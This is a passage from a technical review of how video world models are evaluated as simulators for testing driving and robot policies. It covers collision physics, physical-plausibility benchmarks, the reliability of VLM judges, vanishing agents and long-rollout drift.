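Contact also takes up few frames. If a collision lasts 3 frames of a 49-frame clip and the objects fill 5% of the picture, the contact makes up about 0.3% of the video over which the training loss is averaged.

Even a perfect view of the approach may not determine the outcome. If an object with mass m₁ and speed v hits a stationary object with mass m₂ head-on, and no energy is lost, its speed afterwards is

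v′ = v(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

When a moving object hits a stationary one head-on at 2 metres per second in an elastic collision, it stops if the masses are equal. It bounces back at 1 metre per second if the stationary object is three times as heavy, and carries on at 1 metre per second if the stationary object is a third as heavy. All three cases can begin with identical frames, just as a loaded van and an empty one may look the same from outside. A single convincing video therefore cannot show whether the model gives each outcome the right probability. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every ball the same density, so that its mass could be inferred from its size.

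Small visual differences can matter just as much. In another of their tests, a ball was almost exactly as wide as the gap in front of it, so a difference of about a pixel decided whether it got through. The model generated videos that looked plausible but showed the wrong result. A near miss and a scrape between two cars can differ by centimetres, and a world model's encoder may discard that detail before prediction begins.

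### The case for scale and better data

Kang and colleagues, whose models failed outside their training range, also provide the strongest evidence that more data can help. In a more complex 2D simulator, they combined a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, and tested the models on 10 combinations absent from training. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the training data covered 6 combinations, 18% when it covered 30 and 10% when it covered 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations, they judged 24% abnormal, so model size also helped. The number of training videos grew with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

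Targeted training can also improve motion. Jain and Wu fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated clips and cut its 3D path error from 2.64 to 2.11, while SSIM barely changed. In scenes with new objects and new surroundings, the error fell from 1.98 to 1.48. They picked the best of several saved versions using the same 100 test examples, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) tests extrapolation more directly. It rewards a video model for motion that follows Newton's laws, then evaluates it on higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and different friction than in training. The rewarded model beat an ordinary fine-tuned version on every measure. However, part of the reward favours constant acceleration, which suits a fall or a slide but not the moment of impact. *PhysRVG* does address collisions, and shows examples of several objects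 colliding repeatedly in scenes unlike its training data. These examples show that the model can generate such events, but not how often it gets them right.

The evidence that size alone improves performance is weaker. Begiristain and colleagues found that, when given five opening frames, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 passed 14% of the time, while the 2-billion-parameter version passed 23% of the time. This is one comparison within one model family. The newer Cosmos3-Super did better than both, but its developers had also changed the architecture and the training data.

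The encouraging result on new combinations may not carry over to crash testing, because even the smallest training set in that experiment included every type of interaction between two objects. Recordings of ordinary driving contain many cars, speeds and junctions but hardly any collisions. Developers could add simulated crashes to the training data, but the model would then also learn any errors in how the simulator models impacts.

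## How physical plausibility is scored and how reliable the scores are

The controlled tests compare generated motion with an exact answer from a physics engine. Most published scores for leading video models are not based on such an answer. Researchers instead measure how closely a collection of generated videos resembles real footage, compare each video with a filmed outcome, or have people or a VLM rate it.

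### Distances between collections of videos

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), mentioned earlier, relies on a video-recognition network that converts each clip into a list of numbers called features. For the real clips and the generated ones separately, evaluators compute the mean μ of those lists and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. With subscript 1 for real clips and 2 for generated clips,

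FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, even if no generated clip matches any real one.

FVD therefore cannot identify a faulty clip, and rare events hardly affect it. Suppose that 1 in 500 real clips shows a crash and a model replaces every crash with ordinary driving. The mean then shifts by 1/500 of the distance between crash clips and ordinary ones. FVD squares this shift, so it adds only 1/250,000 of the squared distance to the score. The covariance also changes very little unless the network's features for crash clips are extremely different from those for ordinary clips.

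FVD can still contain some information about physics. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of picking the best of 16 videos that one model, MAGI-1, generated for each scene in Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed physical experiments. Methods that scored higher on Physics-IQ also had lower FVD, with a rank correlation of −0.96. But the comparison covers only one generator and a few selection methods, and both scores improve as the generated videos get closer to the same real footage.

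### Comparison with a filmed outcome

Physics-IQ, introduced in 2025, contains 396 eight-second videos of 66 real experiments with solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. The researchers performed each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles each time. A model that accepts video receives the first 3 seconds, while one that accepts only an image receives only their last frame. Both also receive a text description and must generate the 5 seconds that were held out.

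To compare the result with the real continuation, software marks the pixels that change from one frame to the next. These motion masks yield three measures of overlap:

- spatial overlap, which registers where motion occurs;
- spatiotemporal overlap, which registers where and when it occurs;
- weighted spatial overlap, which registers where and how much.

The first three measures are each an intersection over union, which is the area marked in both videos divided by the area marked in either. If the two marked areas are equal in size and share half their area, the score is 1/3. The fourth measure, mean squared error, compares pixel values directly.

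Two real performances of the same experiment don't match perfectly either, so the benchmark compares the second take with the first and treats that result as the ceiling. Let S, T and W be the average spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted overlaps between generated and real videos, and E the average pixel error. An asterisk marks the same quantity between the two real takes. The original score is

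(S/S* + T/T* + W/W*)/3 − (E − E*)

limited to the range from 0 to 1 and usually multiplied by 100. For the open model Wan 2.2, the three ratios were 54.9%, 17.1% and 35.7%, which average 35.9%. The pixel term took off half a point, for a score of 35.4. Wan was much better at putting motion in the right place than at getting the timing right as well, which the single score conceals.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark, with two of the benchmark's original creators on the team. Of the 198 reference videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained motion unrelated to the experiment, such as movement of the apparatus. Twenty had both faults, so 108 had at least one. The scoring formula also gave more weight to experiments whose two takes matched closely, because it averages over the whole dataset before dividing.

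The team rewrote the descriptions, adapted their format to each model and removed the irrelevant motion from the reference masks. It also replaced the formula with one that scores each video separately:

¼ [min(1, S/S*) + min(1, T/T*) + min(1, W/W*) + min(1, E*/E)]

The final score is the average over all videos. Six models generated four complete sets of 198 videos under the old descriptions and four under the new ones.

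| Model | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan dropped from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last. The rank correlation between the two columns (Kendall's τ) was 0.46, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The new formula alone did not change the order. Removing irrelevant motion cut Wan's original score from 35.4 to 31.1, which suggests that part of its lead came from motion unrelated to the experiments. The new descriptions raised Sora's original score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because they stopped unwanted camera movement.

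Sora's results also varied with the date. Videos from October 2025 scored 42.8 on the original benchmark, while sets from December 2025 and April 2026 scored 13.5 and 12.7. There was only one October run, but the gap between its score and the later ones is far larger than the variation between the April runs. A published score for a model that runs on a company's servers may not describe the version a tester uses a few months later.

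### When several outcomes are possible

Even a flawless recording shows only one possible outcome. Dividing a model's score by the match between two takes of the same set-up allows for small differences between takes, but not for information the model wasn't given. In one Physics-IQ scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original description didn't give the ball's speed, and HunyuanVideo generated a ball that stopped. A slow ball could do that, but the generated video scores lower because the filmed ball hit the duck. Rädsch and colleagues changed the description to say that the ball hits the duck. A safety tester can't specify the outcome in this way, because the test is meant to find out whether the collision happens.

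When one outcome is much more common than the other, comparison with a single recording favours models that never generate the rarer one. Suppose that a certain kind of encounter ends safely 80% of the time and in a crash 20% of the time, and that the starting frames don't show which ending will follow. A model that generates both endings in those proportions matches the recording in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases, whereas a model that never generates a crash matches it in 80%.

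Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid the filmed reference by comparing two objects in the same generated video. Two blocks of different mass, for example, should reach the bottom of identical ramps at the same moment. If a physical law requires two measured quantities a and b to be equal, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

so blocks that arrive after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds score 0.8. The benchmark has 529 scenes, some of them edited copies of others with new backgrounds, and covers eight phenomena. For projectiles and collisions, it checks only whether the two distances come out in the right order.

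Wan 2.2 scored highest of six generators, at 0.42. Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.41 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.38, while two versions of Cosmos 2.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15. All six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. On the collision task, in which a ball knocks a block along a surface, no model scored above 0.08. Random guessing would order two distances correctly half the time, so scores that low suggest that many videos failed in some other way, perhaps because the block did not move properly.

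This method misses errors that change every measurement by the same factor. If gravity in the generated world were half its real strength, two falling balls would both take longer to land, but the ratio of their fall times would still be correct, so the score would be perfect. A driving simulator with a similar fault in its braking could treat all cars consistently and still get every stopping distance wrong.

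### What human raters judge

Human raters need no reference video and can accept any outcome that looks possible, but their scores depend heavily on the question and the scale. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with earlier ones. It reports that 12 people rated VideoPhy-2's 6,800 videos on whether they follow or violate physical rules, and that 65 people rated WorldModelBench's 4,421 videos, scoring 0 or 1 on each of five laws. Lin and colleagues object that a yes-or-no score treats a slightly wrong path as no better than an object flying upwards, and that recent models easily reach full marks on WorldModelBench.

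In their own benchmark, raters score videos from 1 to 5 on 13 laws, with two to four laws relevant to each video. Raters also judge whether the video matches its description, whether events occur in a sensible order and whether objects persist. The team recruited 459 people, each of whom rated about 13 videos, and kept the ratings of 352 after quality checks. When two raters compared the same pair of videos and both had a preference, they agreed 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The team reports agreement of 70% for WorldModelBench and 75 to 80% for VideoPhy-2.

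Average ratings are much more stable than individual judgements. When Lin and colleagues repeatedly split the raters in half, the two groups ranked the eight video models in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. The ratings are therefore good for ranking models but unreliable for judging whether a particular rollout is physically sound.

Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1 tied for first place with 3.28 out of 5, though Veo was clearly better at fluids and Wan slightly better at solid objects. The larger version of Cosmos 2.5 scored 2.91 and the smaller 2.58. Averaged over all eight models, solid-body motion, which includes collisions, scored lowest at 2.79, compared with 3.08 for fluids and 3.24 for light and shadow.

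The prompts in this test state the expected result. For instance, "A ball rolls across a table" became a prompt in which the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This gives raters a clear standard, but the test measures whether a model can depict an event on request. In a closed-loop driving test, no prompt states that a crash is coming, so a model could earn high ratings for collisions in prompted videos and still omit them when it has to predict what happens next.

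### Glitches in current models

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) asked 90 people with science or engineering degrees to look for specific physical faults in 12,718 generated videos. Two of them examined each video independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Five models generated the videos from the first frames and captions of real clips.

| Model | Third-person videos with a glitch | First-person videos with a glitch |
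|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

The models' order partly reverses between the two views. First-person results are arguably more relevant to cars and robots, whose cameras move with the machine, although these clips show people working in kitchens. The percentages also count any visible fault, so a video in which an object briefly changes texture counts the same as one in which a hand passes through a pan. The experts rated severity separately, and the five models' averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.9 on a five-point scale.

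Other scores barely differ among the leading models. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of models for robots and vehicles, gives summary scores for generating video from an image: 82.8 for Cosmos3-Super, 82.7 for Cosmos3-Nano, 82.6 for Veo 3.1 and 81.3 for Wan 2.2. For video from text alone, the same models scored 80.0, 79.4, 79.1 and 78.0. But Cosmos3-Nano scored only 29.1 in the revised Physics-IQ test, and Cosmos3-Super passed at most 30% of the time in the controlled tests by Begiristain and colleagues. The scales are not comparable, but a summary score above 80 does not mean that a model gets four out of five physical events right.

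NVIDIA also reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a specially trained version of Cosmos 3 as the best open-source model for image-to-video generation. This is a general ranking, not a test of collisions or contact.

### How well VLM judges detect physical errors

Human rating is slow, so many benchmarks use a vision-language model (VLM) as the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared ten such judges with 16 untrained viewers on an equal mix of real clips and generated clips with a clear glitch. The score is the share of real clips that a judge accepts as realistic minus the share of flawed clips that it accepts, so a judge that cannot tell them apart scores zero.

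The viewers scored between 25 and 37 points on third-person videos, depending on the generator, and between 48 and 62 on first-person ones. The best VLM judges scored 19 on third-person videos and 10 on first-person ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the flawed third-person videos and 90% of the flawed first-person ones. If the viewers accepted 90% of the real third-person clips, their scores of 25 to 37 mean they also accepted 53 to 65% of the flawed ones.

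Matched pairs make the task easier, because the judge knows that exactly one of two similar videos breaks a physical rule. IntPhys2, a test with 506 such pairs, covers basic expectations, such as that objects do not vanish or pass through each other. Internò and colleagues report that people identify the impossible video 96.4% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 53.8% and Gemini 2.5 scored 55.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models are now old, but in the paired-object tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 54.5% of the time about whether a video obeyed the stated law. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the four judges, at 66%, but none of them exceeded 56% on the collision task.

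Some judges look accurate because they call nearly every video plausible. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImplausiBench, a benchmark of 150 real videos and 150 generated ones that start from the same frames but contain a physical violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct account of all the real videos but only 41.3% of the implausible ones. *TRAVL* also reports a test of whether language models could answer the multiple-choice questions without the videos. On an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, GPT-4o got 51.2% right this way, against 20% for guessing. On ImplausiBench it got about 22%, against 14.3% for guessing, so some clues in the wording may remain.

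### A geometric alternative

Internò and colleagues propose a score that involves no language model and no training on physics. An image-recognition network converts each frame into a feature vector, so a video becomes a path through feature space. If zₜ is the vector for frame t, the step to the next frame is vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, and the angle between successive steps is

θₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

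They hypothesize that natural motion produces a fairly smooth path, while an object that vanishes or passes through a wall makes the path bend or jump. The method computes the average angle, how much the angle and step length vary, the acceleration, and the error of a simple linear forecast of the next vector. For each of four networks, it then uses whichever of these signals worked best on a set of validation videos.

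On IntPhys2, each network picked the impossible video 59 to 62% of the time, only slightly better than the VLM judges. A majority vote of the four networks reached 77.5%, and using the answer from whichever network was most confident reached 93.3%. These gains are surprisingly large. If four networks were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote with ties broken at random would reach only about 65%. The networks' errors must therefore be unusually complementary, and the result needs replication.

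Comparing videos in pairs also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a tester normally has a single rollout and no matching video. A fairer measure is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible video scores as less plausible than a randomly chosen possible one. This was 82% for the most-confident rule and 57 to 61% for single networks.

A practical test gave the method stronger support. When it chose among 16 videos from MAGI-1 for each Physics-IQ scene, the benchmark score rose from 50.0 to 64.5. Choosing the best video every time would have raised it to 72.9. The selected videos tended to contain less motion, which Internò and colleagues interpret as a sign that the method removes spurious movement. That tendency needs checking for crash testing, because a real impact is also an abrupt change. The method also gives a video the same score when it is played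 backwards.

### Finer questions and fine-tuning

Defenders of VLM judges argue that the judges fail because the questions are too broad, and Lin and colleagues found support for this. On videos of fluids, human ratings averaged 3.57 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1.86 with only the general criterion and 3.29 with specific sub-questions about what to look for. On solid objects the improvement was smaller, from 1.76 to 2.29, against a human average of 2.95. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning further improved the ratings for solid objects but made those for fluids worse.

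*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) first asks whether an object is present, then whether it performs the right action, and only then whether the motion obeys physics. A "no" at one step counts as a "no" for every question that depends on it. On 195 videos, the resulting scores correlated at 0.48 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.38 when a vision-language model answered directly and 0.35 for the automatic judge from VideoPhy-2. The scores still accounted for only about 23% of the variation in the ratings. The weakest step was answering the questions, as GPT-5.5 got only about 65% of them right.

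Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhyMetric*, report a sharper contrast. Their benchmark has eight yes-or-no questions for each of 1,115 scenes, and the accuracy of all three judges fell to chance when one generic question about plausibility replaced the eight specific ones. Much of that drop probably comes from the design, because the answer is "yes" for half of the specific questions and "no" for the other half. A judge that repeats one general verdict will therefore match about half of the answers, whatever its ability.

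Fine-tuning is the other proposed remedy. Lin and colleagues trained a small open judge on human ratings of seven video models and tested it on Veo 3.1, which they had left out of training. The judge's average ratings differed from the human averages by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Averages can agree even when individual ratings are wrong, because ratings that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

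The experiment by Motamed and colleagues shows a drawback that averages can hide. They fine-tuned a judge, LLaVA-NeXT, on 3,482 plausible and implausible videos. Their own version, TRAVL, also tracks small patches of the picture from frame to frame. The table gives the results for classifying each ImplausiBench video only as plausible or implausible.

| Version of the judge | Real videos it accepted | Implausible videos it caught |
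|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 98.7% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.3% | 83.3% |
| TRAVL | 57.3% | 84.0% |

Training raised average accuracy over the two halves from 54% to 71%, but the improved judge rejected 43% of real videos. A tester who used it to discard implausible rollouts would also lose a large share of the plausible ones. If it rejected plausible crashes more often than plausible near misses, the filtering would lower the measured crash rate.

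### Whether the scores predict a correct safety test

The benchmarks here validate their scores against filmed experiments, physical laws, staged violations or human opinion. None has shown that a world model with a better plausibility score more accurately predicts a driving policy's collision rate or a robot's success rate. Driving benchmarks such as WorldLens score traffic scenes directly, but a model can generate realistic traffic and still produce too many or too few crashes.

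Plausibility scores will probably miss the most important error, in which the model replaces a crash with ordinary driving, as in the rear-end collision described earlier. Even a perfect judge of physics would accept the resulting video, and a closed-loop test has no matching recording that would expose the mistake.

To link plausibility scores to accuracy, researchers would have to run the same policies in many world models, measure how far each model's collision or success rates differ from real ones, and check whether models with better scores have smaller errors. Six models would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of six models have a Kendall correlation of 0.6 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Until such a study exists, a high plausibility score is no evidence that a simulator reproduces the crashes a policy would really have, though a low score is a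 good reason to distrust the simulator.

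## Vanishing agents and long-rollout drift in driving video

General tests of plausibility rarely check whether every car and pedestrian stays in the scene for the length of a drive, but two benchmarks for driving video, DrivingGen and WorldLens, do. DrivingGen counts agents that vanish without cause, and WorldLens also lets a driving policy steer through the generated world.

### How DrivingGen scores agents and motion

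*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models: seven general video generators, two Cosmos models built for robotics, and five driving models, including Vista and GEM. Each model received a front-camera image with a description of the scene and generated 100 frames. Half of the 400 test clips are internet footage from around the world. The other half come from five driving datasets and include a recorded ego path for the model to follow.

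To find vanishing agents, software detects the agents in the first frame and tracks each one through the video. When one disappears, a VLM judge receives the first and last frames that show the agent and the first frame without it. The judge classifies the disappearance as natural or unnatural. A disappearance is natural if, for example, a car leaves the view or passes behind a truck. A video fails if any agent disappears unnaturally, and the score is the share of videos that pass. A separate score compares each agent's image features from frame to frame to detect changes in colour, texture or shape.

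A generated video has no record of how its camera moved, so the evaluators have to estimate the ego path. Their software matches distinctive points between frames, estimates depth with a neural network, and solves for the camera movement that explains how the points shifted. This can fail on badly distorted video. Excluding the failures would make the worst models look better than they are, so Zhou and colleagues fill in the missing path by continuing the last known motion at constant speed, with small random changes of direction. In a trial on 20 Vista videos, the method recovered 17 paths without this rule and all 20 with it, while the average path error rose from 15.2 to 16.8 metres.

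The table gives results for eight of the models on the clips with a recorded path. The motion score is higher when cars drive smoothly and lower when they barely move.

| Model | Image quality (higher is better) | Motion score (higher is better) | Videos with no unnatural disappearance | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | 0.547 | 0.686 | 97.1% | 30.0 m |
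| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | 0.574 | 0.677 | 94.7% | 33.4 m |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.508 | 0.642 | 90.3% | 27.4 m |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 0.476 | 0.642 | 89.9% | 22.4 m |
| Vista (driving) | 0.415 | 0.605 | 86.8% | 19.7 m |
| UniFuture (driving) | 0.401 | 0.535 | 87.6% | 20.2 m |
| GEM (driving) | 0.448 | 0.509 | 74.6% | 25.7 m |
| VaViM (driving) | 0.491 | 0.194 | 97.3% | 41.9 m |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models look better but break physics, while driving models move realistically but look worse. The table supports the claim about driving models' motion only for following a path. Kling and Gen-3, both general models, have higher motion scores than any of the driving models and lose fewer agents than most of them. General models usually take only an image and text, so they probably stray from the path partly because they don't receive it as input. VaViM loses few agents but has by far the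 lowest motion score. Perhaps little moves in its videos, which would give agents few chances to vanish.

Each percentage is based on about 200 videos, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The check starts from agents in the first frame, so it misses duplicates that appear later. Zhou and colleagues compared six of their scores with human preferences, but not the disappearance score. VLM judges overlook many visible faults, so the true number of unnatural disappearances could be higher.

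Even Kling's failure rate of about 3% is high compared with the rates of the events a safety test has to count. Policy A in the earlier example collides in 0.2% of encounters. The car would never have hit most of the vanished agents, but losing even a few that it would have hit could remove a large share of the collisions.

### Appearance, geometry and closed-loop driving in WorldLens

*WorldLens* divides its 24 measures into five aspects:

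- Generation covers the look and stability of the video, including agreement between cameras.
- Reconstruction tests whether the frames fit together into one 3D scene that changes over time.
- Action-following tests how an existing driving policy behaves in the generated world.
- Downstream tasks test whether perception software trained on real footage still works on the video.
- Human preference covers realism, physical plausibility, 3D consistency and safe behaviour.

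Vehicles that looked realistic did not always have usable geometry. OpenDWM generated the most realistic vehicles of six models, according to an image classifier, but a 3D object detector scored lowest on its videos, at 22.0%, compared with 33.2% for DiST-4D and 44.7% for real footage. The gap between generated and real footage was wider for 3D tracking, which requires each vehicle to keep its identity and follow a coherent path. Tracking scores were 6.9% for OpenDWM, 15.3% for DiST-4D (the best model) and 36.3% for real footage.

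In the reconstruction test, videos from MagicDrive and DreamForge produced scenes full of "floaters", fragments that hang in the air because object positions are inconsistent across frames. OpenDWM did much better, with a reconstruction error of 0.065, close to the 0.056 for real footage. Its frames fit together well, but a detector still has trouble locating the vehicles in them.

Ten annotators, working in two groups, produced 26,808 scores with written reasons. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models averaged between 2 and 3. OpenDWM scored highest for realism, at 2.76, and DiST-4D scored highest for physical plausibility, at 2.58. Videos with sudden collisions score lower on the safety scale, and *WorldLens* proposes using the ratings as a reward for training future models. This could train a model to avoid generating the crashes that a tester needs to see.

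Across five models, the policy scored between 71% and 79% on safety, progress and comfort in open loop, but in closed loop it completed only 6.9% to 13.5% of the route before a collision, a departure from the road or a timeout. *WorldLens* gives no route-completion figure for the same policy with real sensor data, so the policy may have caused some of these failures. Errors in the generated video add false collisions, which make a policy look more dangerous than it is.

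### Why agents vanish or double

A conventional simulator keeps a list of all agents and updates it whether or not a camera can see them. Most video models have no such list. Wang and colleagues explain that an autoregressive video model's memory of the world is implicit and tied to recent frames. Models such as OmniDreams receive boxes for the agents from outside the network at every step.

GAIA-2's context covers only about a second of driving, so if a truck hides a cyclist for two seconds, no frame showing the cyclist remains in context when the truck has passed. The model then generates whatever usually appears behind a truck, which may be an empty road. Doubling could arise in a similar way, if the model fills a gap with a new car and the original then reappears. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

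Controlled tests show that video models lose hidden objects. *MemoBench* (2026) uses 360 videos in which something disappears and later returns, and none of the ten models it tested reliably kept track of what was hidden. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), a moving screen covers three objects and then uncovers them. In a video generated by Seedance 2.5, the screen moved away and all three objects suddenly appeared in an empty area.

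A longer memory may not be enough to stop agents from vanishing. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, which predicts abstract features of the coming frames instead of pixels, kept an object in its predictions after something had hidden it. In one version, the score for the object's presence fell from 0.92 to 0.00 between the first and second prediction steps, each of which covers 0.27 seconds. The model's encoder still registered the object perfectly, so the prediction stage dropped information that was available. V-JEPA 2 is not a driving simulator, but the same fault could occur in one.

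Surround-view models must also coordinate their cameras, so that a car leaving the front camera's view enters a side camera's at the right moment and in the right place. *WorldLens* measures how well neighbouring views agree by matching image features where they overlap. Real footage scored 571 and the six models scored between 186 and 390, even though the best of them, DiST-4D, had real frames to work from. The low scores mean that the views disagree. Cars vanishing or doubling at the boundary would be a natural result, but the scores do not establish that this happens.

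None of this shows how much each cause contributes in traffic, where agents in plain view also disappear. To find out, researchers would have to change only the memory, or only the link between cameras, in one driving model and count the agents that vanish. When agents vanish just before an impact, the cause may instead be in the training data.

### How drift builds up

Drift starts because the model is ordinarily trained to predict frames from a real history, but in a rollout its context soon fills with frames it generated. These contain small errors, such as a blurred lane marking or a slightly displaced car. The training histories had no such errors, so the next frames are usually a little worse, and they enter the context in turn. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. It is the practical source of the compounding errors that the simulation lemma bounds.

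*HorizonDrive* (2026), which introduces a driving model designed to resist drift, found that errors grew stronger as a rollout lengthened. Early errors were similar across scenes, while later ones were more specific to each scene. A general correction may therefore work better early in a rollout, before the content of the scene has changed.

### Turns, stops and sideways sliding

In *Orbis*, Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025) measured drift in several driving models and built their own. They selected 400 clips in which the car was already turning, because turning reveals streets that the starting frames do not show. Existing models handled straight roads well, but on turns their frames blurred and the car often stopped too early. In one example, the car in Vista's video stopped within 10 seconds. In other videos, the car jittered or slid sideways, which a car cannot do while its tyres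 grip the road.

Over the first six seconds of these turns, Orbis had an FVD of 232, compared with 317 for Cosmos, 357 for GEM and 414 for Vista. Because a score for a whole video can hide a late decline, Mousakhan and colleagues also calculated FVD separately for four-second windows up to 20 seconds. Orbis stayed fairly stable. On a more general set of drives, Cosmos did well in the early windows but degraded quickly, whereas GEM started badly and held up better later, so a ranking from short clips can reverse in a longer test.

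FVD is not very sensitive to the motion of the ego vehicle, so the team added a test of trajectories. A neural network estimates the path in each real and generated video. Let d be the distance between two paths, and let δ be the distance from a path to its k-th nearest neighbour among paths of the same kind, real or generated. Then

precision = share of generated paths g for which some real path r has d(g, r) < δ(r)

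recall = share of real paths r for which some generated path g has d(r, g) < δ(g)

Precision is low when the model generates unrealistic paths, and recall is low when it leaves out kinds of driving that really occur. The researchers used one distance that ignores speed and a stricter one that compares positions at the same moments.

| Measure | Orbis | Vista | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, ignoring speed | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
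| Precision, including speed | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Recall, ignoring speed | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Recall, including speed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

When the comparison includes speed, three quarters of Vista's turns and more than half of Orbis's resemble no real turn in the set. The table has no score for a second set of real turns, which would probably also score below 1.

The models generated the ego motion freely in these runs, whereas in a closed-loop test the policy supplies it. Mousakhan and colleagues also trained a version of Orbis that accepts steering and speed. Over five seconds, its average distance from the real path was 2.4 metres, compared with 5.2 metres without those inputs. Some of that distance may come from errors in estimating the path, but 2.4 metres is more than the width of most cars, and an error that large could turn a collision into a near miss.

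The models that failed were based on video diffusion, which uses continuous latents, while the token-based GAIA-1 had shown no trouble with turns. To test whether continuous latents caused the failures, the researchers built a continuous and a discrete version of Orbis around the same encoder. Both could produce long rollouts, and the continuous one was clearly better, which rules out continuous latents as the general cause. The discrete version repeated the previous frame's token at about 45% of positions, compared with 29% in real video, and it missed small movements of objects.

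Mousakhan and colleagues could not determine why much larger diffusion models fail. They suspect tendencies inherited from Stable Video Diffusion, the general image-to-video model from which many of these larger models derive. They also acknowledge that the varied futures Orbis generates from the same start do not seem to occur with their true probabilities, which matters for estimating risk.

### Training on generated context

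The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to include damaged histories in training. A simple way is to add random noise to the context, as Orbis does for half of the training examples that include context. Running the model on its own output and training it on the resulting histories matches real use more closely.

*HorizonDrive* does this in two stages. The developers first let an ordinary driving model generate a long rollout, then train it to take a stretch of that rollout as history and produce the real frames that followed at that point in the recording. Training begins with badly degraded histories from late in the rollout and moves towards milder, earlier ones. The trained model is stable but slow, so in the second stage it serves as the teacher for a faster student model. The teacher generates 40 frames at a time, and the student generates 10 in only four denoising steps. Both continue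 from their own output, which lets the student learn from sequences longer than the teacher can generate in one pass.

*HorizonDrive* reduced FVD by 37% on 20-second clips from the driving dataset nuScenes, compared with the best earlier models for long streaming video. It reduced a measure of error in the shape of the ego path by only 9%, so the pictures improved much more than the motion. The paper also shows examples lasting a minute or more, but gives no scores for them.

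*Directional Pullback Regularization for Long-Horizon Rollout of Latent World Models* (2026) tested how long these training rollouts need to be. It trains a driving model that predicts compact states, with an added geometric penalty. With one-step training, the penalty greatly reduced the position error at the end of a rollout, but the simulated car had almost stopped by then. Three-step training preserved more forward motion, and ten-step training gave the best overall result over 10 seconds. The one-step model would look successful if judged only by position error, and it could also look safe in a collision test because a nearly stationary car is unlikely to hit anything.

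Training a model to recover might also teach it to erase real hazards, and these scores would not reveal that. The model learns to turn strange-looking histories back into recorded driving, nearly all of which is ordinary. If a car slides across the lane in a rollout, the model might correct the slide as if it were an error. This is conjecture, but a tester could check it by starting rollouts in the middle of recorded crashes and counting how many return to normal traffic.

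### Adding memory

A model that recovers well from blurred frames can still lose a cyclist who is hidden from view. Memory addresses this problem, and Wang and colleagues describe two kinds. Implicit memory keeps compressed internal records of earlier frames and retrieves those relevant to the current view. It is compact, but details can fade over long runs. Explicit memory stores past observations in a 3D map, where they do not fade with time.

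A map works better for buildings than for traffic. A parked van hidden by a bus stays at its stored position, but a moving van will be somewhere else when the bus has passed. The system therefore has to update hidden agents as well as remember them. Wang and colleagues report one method that does this for off-screen objects, and others that store each object's identity or path. It is unclear how well these methods work in dense traffic, and the *MemoBench* results from June 2026 suggest that the general problem remained unsolved.

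Other designs try to limit drift through the model's structure. Zeng and Dong cite Epona, which separates predicting change over time from generating detail within each frame, and LongDWM, which uses fine-grained motion to supervise coarser predictions.

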